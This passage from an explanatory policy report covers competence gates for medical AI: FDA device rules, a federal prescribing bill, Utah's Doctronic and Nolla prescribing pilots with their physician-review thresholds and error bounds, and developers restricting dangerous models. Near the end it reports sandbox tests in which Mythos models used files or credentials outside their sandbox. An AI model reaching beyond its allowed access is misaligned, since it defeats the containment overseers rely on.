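Device regulation can demand better performance than licensing does. Hunt and colleagues note that the FDA expects an autonomous diagnostic device to show, with statistical confidence, that it is right more than 80% of the time both for people with a disease and for people without it. The ophthalmologists who detected 30% to 40% of cases would have failed that standard. Hunt and colleagues can imagine state boards licensing models for single tasks, but insist on rigorous testing of each one. They also warn that requiring AI only to match an average clinician might produce a cheaper substitute for doctors when patients could have had something better.

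Device law also applies nationally. Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues (2026), in *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*, compare recent state AI laws with the inconsistent state device rules that existed before 1976, and fear that the same fragmentation will return. Their argument applies specifically to state licensing, because a federal licence like the one Bergman wants would largely avoid this fragmentation.

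The FDA may be able to borrow the useful parts of licensing. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians qualify. The FDA would evaluate the finished product as people will use it, not just the model inside it.

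DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes a two-stage evaluation. Tests would first cover clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and performance in different settings. The developer would then confirm the results with real-world evidence, which might range from past records to a "shadow" trial, in which the product runs alongside normal care without affecting it. The FDA also suggests comparing products with a median clinician. If the FDA adopted that standard, device regulation would lose some of the advantage Hunt and colleagues see in it.

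The amount of testing would depend on risk. The FDA's draft scale combines how independently a product acts with how much harm a wrong output could cause, so a product that only provides information would usually need less evidence than one that changes a patient's dose. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would need, or which AI products count as devices.

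The second gap matters because device rules can't protect patients from products they don't cover. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA relaxed some device requirements for software that supports clinical decisions. The August paper isn't even draft guidance, and the FDA's page on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments closed on October 19, 2026.

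### The Healthy Technology Act

One bill in Congress would combine the two systems. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, introduced by Representative David Schweikert in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The AI would need authorisation from the state involved and approval, clearance or authorisation from the FDA.

Under the bill, an AI could prescribe only if both the state and the FDA allowed it, so a lenient state could not permit it alone. But the bill mainly changes a legal definition. According to Legisletter's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, it provides no funding and creates no new federal programme. States would have to work out the supervision, discipline and retesting that Bressman and his colleagues describe.

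The House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Schweikert introduced it. It had no cosponsors in April 2026, and PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* still lists it as in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Some states have acted without waiting for Congress, and Utah already allows AI to prescribe certain drugs in pilot programmes.

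## Gates in use: prescribing agents and restricted models

Utah has let several companies pilot AI agents for clinical work that state rules normally reserve for licensed people. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a rule for one company and one kind of work, initially for up to 12 months, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Two of these pilots involve prescriptions. Doctronic's agent renews clinicians' existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health's agent issues first prescriptions for acne. Both pilots are competence gates because doctors check less of an agent's work as its record grows.

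Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Bressman said Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. The state disagrees. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence, and the office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Each agreement also covers a far narrower range of work than a doctor's licence.

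### Doctronic: renewing existing prescriptions

Utah and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025 and announced the pilot in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the agent to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agent can't start a new treatment or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

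The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The monitoring exclusion is not entirely clear, because the same memo proposes requiring recent blood tests for some drugs still on the list. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets.

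To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system compares the label with a national prescription database. It then checks eight things: the drug and dose, the reason for taking it, whether it is working, side effects, interactions, recent changes in health, allergies and current symptoms.

The agent must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside clinical guidelines, if the information conflicts (for example, the database shows a newer dose), or if the patient may be having a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review.

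The original agreement set three phases:

1. *Review before issue.* For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. *Review after issue.* For the next 1,000 patients, the agent sends renewals directly and physicians check all of its decisions afterwards.
3. *Sampling.* Physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. There is also a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review.

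#### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions

Published accounts differ on the scope of the first phase. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives it as the first 250 patients, while *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gives it as the first 250 renewals of each drug class.

The signed agreement supports Stanford's version, but the state later changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Dinsmore's version is closer to the current rule.

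The change makes the gate much stricter. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the agreement's class for preventing blood clots, so 250 renewals spread evenly over the whole list would have included about seven for those drugs. Seven correct renewals are compatible with an error rate as high as 35%, while 250 are compatible with a rate of at most 1.2%. If the medication groups follow the agreement's nine drug classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches the second phase.

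#### Agreement with physicians

Doctronic's main evidence before launch came from a different task. Its proposal cites a study, co-written by two of the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI and the clinicians chose the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans matched in 99.2%.

The difference between those figures suggests either that different diagnoses often led to the same treatment or that the standard for matching plans was fairly loose. Either way, the 99.2% figure is weak evidence about renewals, because urgent-care patients usually arrive with a new complaint, while a safe renewal depends on noticing what has changed since the last prescription.

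The pilot should produce better evidence, but the agreement sets no minimum for any of the benchmarks it lists for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. Reaching 250 prescriptions shows only that the reviews took place, so much depends on how the office judges the results.

The agreement also lets Doctronic keep improving the system, including by using clinical outcomes in training, and doesn't require the reviews to restart after a change. The version used under light supervision in phase 3 could therefore differ from the one physicians checked in phase 1.

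#### Results so far

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* after about three months. The pilot was still in phase 1, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Physicians had disagreed with the AI in some cases, which Doctronic rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

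These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence of how safe the agent would be alone, since a physician was still approving every renewal. The update also doesn't give the number of renewals or disagreements, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

In May 2026, the state still described the pilot as being in phase 1. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the office has to decide on any extension.

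### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription involves clinical judgement, because someone has to reassess the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

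The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the agent was required to make many of the checks the board wanted. It also reminded the board that its role is advisory, but invited it to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

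The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's main argument, which applies mostly to phases 2 and 3, when a renewal can reach the pharmacy before any physician sees it.

Much of the dispute is about what the task includes. Doctronic describes renewals as routine, guideline-based work. The board describes each one as a small medical review, and Stanford Law School adds that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. An agent that made every renewal decision correctly could still remove that opportunity. A job analyst would try to settle what the task includes before testing anyone, because the two descriptions call for different tests.

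Two weeks later, the state responded more fully in its memo, noting that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills using only dispensing records. Requiring a full health record would hold the agent to a higher standard than many doctors and pharmacists meet. But the state also conceded that missing records matter most for long-term conditions, which are the pilot's focus. For example, a pharmacy database won't show that a patient's kidneys have started to fail.

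As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and record why any patients declined both. The office also proposed removing flecainide and adding checks for several other drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the agent would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke-like emergency, new painkillers and recent or planned procedures. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician.

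The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss pilots. The objection didn't stop the Doctronic pilot, but it seems to have given the board more influence over later ones.

### Nolla Health: first prescriptions for acne

Nolla's pilot, which began in October 2026, gives an agent more to decide. Patients photograph their faces and supply a medical history. The app then calculates an acne severity score and chooses a treatment.

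The state's FAQ names tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin, as examples of what the agent may prescribe. The agent may not prescribe any oral or hormonal treatment, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects. The system must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or a condition that makes the treatment unsafe.

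Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review. According to Sunil, doctors approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th, the agent issues prescriptions and doctors review them afterwards. After that, they review only a sample.

The state's description adds conditions that Doctronic's original agreement lacked. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the agent and the physicians must agree in at least 95% of cases, and the agent must not have missed any "hard stops", which are cases it had to block or refer. The FAQ requires this record across "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of only 100 prescriptions. If the state applies its published standard, completing 100 prescriptions won't be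 enough by itself to advance.

Some demotions are automatic. A critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event returns the agent to full physician review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours.

The state also seems to have learned from Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later asked Doctronic to change them. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms to limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

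### What the review counts can establish

Applying the 3/n rule to the review counts gives these upper bounds on the error rate, at 95% confidence.

| Point in the pilot | Cases reviewed | Upper bound if there were no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, end of review before issue | 100 | 3% |
| Doctronic, review before issue for one medication group | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nolla, end of full review after issue | 500 | 0.6% |
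| Doctronic, first two phases of the original agreement | 1,250 | 0.24% |

Whether these figures are low enough depends on the harm an error could do. An error rate of 3% may be tolerable if most errors mean choosing a less effective cream. For blood thinners, 1.2% would be worrying, since it could mean 12 unsafe renewals in every 1,000.

The bounds are also best cases, since they assume no errors. Doctronic's reviewers have already disagreed with the AI, although the bound can still apply to serious errors if reviewers find none. Nolla's 95% requirement allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and an agent with exactly five could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

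Nolla's rule about hard stops is less strict than it looks, because its strictness depends on how many ineligible patients come up. If only five of the first 100 patients were pregnant or otherwise ineligible, and the agent caught all five, it could still be missing as many as 45% of such patients. Planted test cases would help, and outside auditors could supply them when they stress-test the safeguards, as the state says they will.

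Sampling finds frequent errors quickly but is slow to find rare ones. Suppose Doctronic's agent handles 1,000 renewals in a month and gets ten wrong. A 5% sample would contain 50 renewals and have about a 60% chance of missing all ten errors. After two months at that rate, the chance of having sampled no errors would still be about 36%, and patients would already have received the drugs.

### Did either pilot analyse abilities?

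Neither pilot seems to have used a task-ability analysis. Doctronic's eight checks are a fairly good task list because a reviewer can see whether the agent did each one. Physicians also assess its history-taking, interaction screening and clinical reasoning separately. But the agreement doesn't link the checks to abilities, set a minimum level for any ability, or require ability tests. Nolla's gate likewise depends on whether the agent agrees with physicians about actual patients.

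That was probably the right choice, because both tasks are narrow, physicians can check real cases, and an ability score would be too imprecise to replace those checks. The urgent-care study shows the risk of relying on indirect evidence, since nobody established that urgent care and prescription renewals make the same demands.

Job analysis could still help decide which evidence should count for which drugs. The state advances medication groups separately, which assumes that a good record carries over within a group but not between groups. If the groups follow the agreement's drug classes, that assumption is doubtful for some of them. The class for digestion and nutrition contains both folic acid and metoclopramide, a nausea drug that can cause lasting movement disorders. An agent could meet most of its quota by renewing vitamins and then qualify to renew metoclopramide with little supervision.

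It would make more sense to group drugs by what the agent has to notice and what happens if it doesn't. The state's extra questions for blood thinners follow this reasoning, working back from the ways a renewal could hurt someone to the information the agent needs. This approach is closer to task-oriented job analysis than to ability testing, and the state used it only after the pilot had begun.

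### Restricting a model because it is dangerous

Utah gradually loosens its limits on an agent that performs well. Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot, by contrast, have recently restricted models because the models' skills could help an attacker.

#### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

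Fable's safeguards restrict actions, since they apply to particular kinds of request no matter who makes them, while Mythos's application process restricts users. Neither changes what the underlying model can do.

The choice of fields suggests that the trigger was the model's ability to do dangerous work, not a record of bad behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. But a model that stays within its limits can still help a malicious user, so there is still reason to check who is using it.

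A high cybersecurity score for Mythos 5.2 may also overstate what a firm could do with Fable 5.2, because the safeguards may block some of the work.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot restricted the model itself, removing cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

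The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. One likely reason is that much of what an attacker needs, such as reading code and finding mistakes in it, is also part of ordinary programming. The test scores measure the removal's effect but don't establish that a particular score prompted it. Moonshot cited the risk of misuse, but doesn't seem to have tied its decision to a threshold, which a formal hazard gate would require.

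A restriction on the model affects every user, including a security team that wants to defend its own systems. Anthropic's approach can give such a team more access than the public has. Moonshot couldn't rely on that approach because it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, which it did in November. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without Moonshot's approval and could try to restore the missing skills with further training.

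Publishing the weights also makes the decision very hard to reverse. Utah can end a pilot at any time, and Anthropic can stop serving a customer who misuses Mythos. If somebody finds a dangerous new use for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot can release a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people already have.
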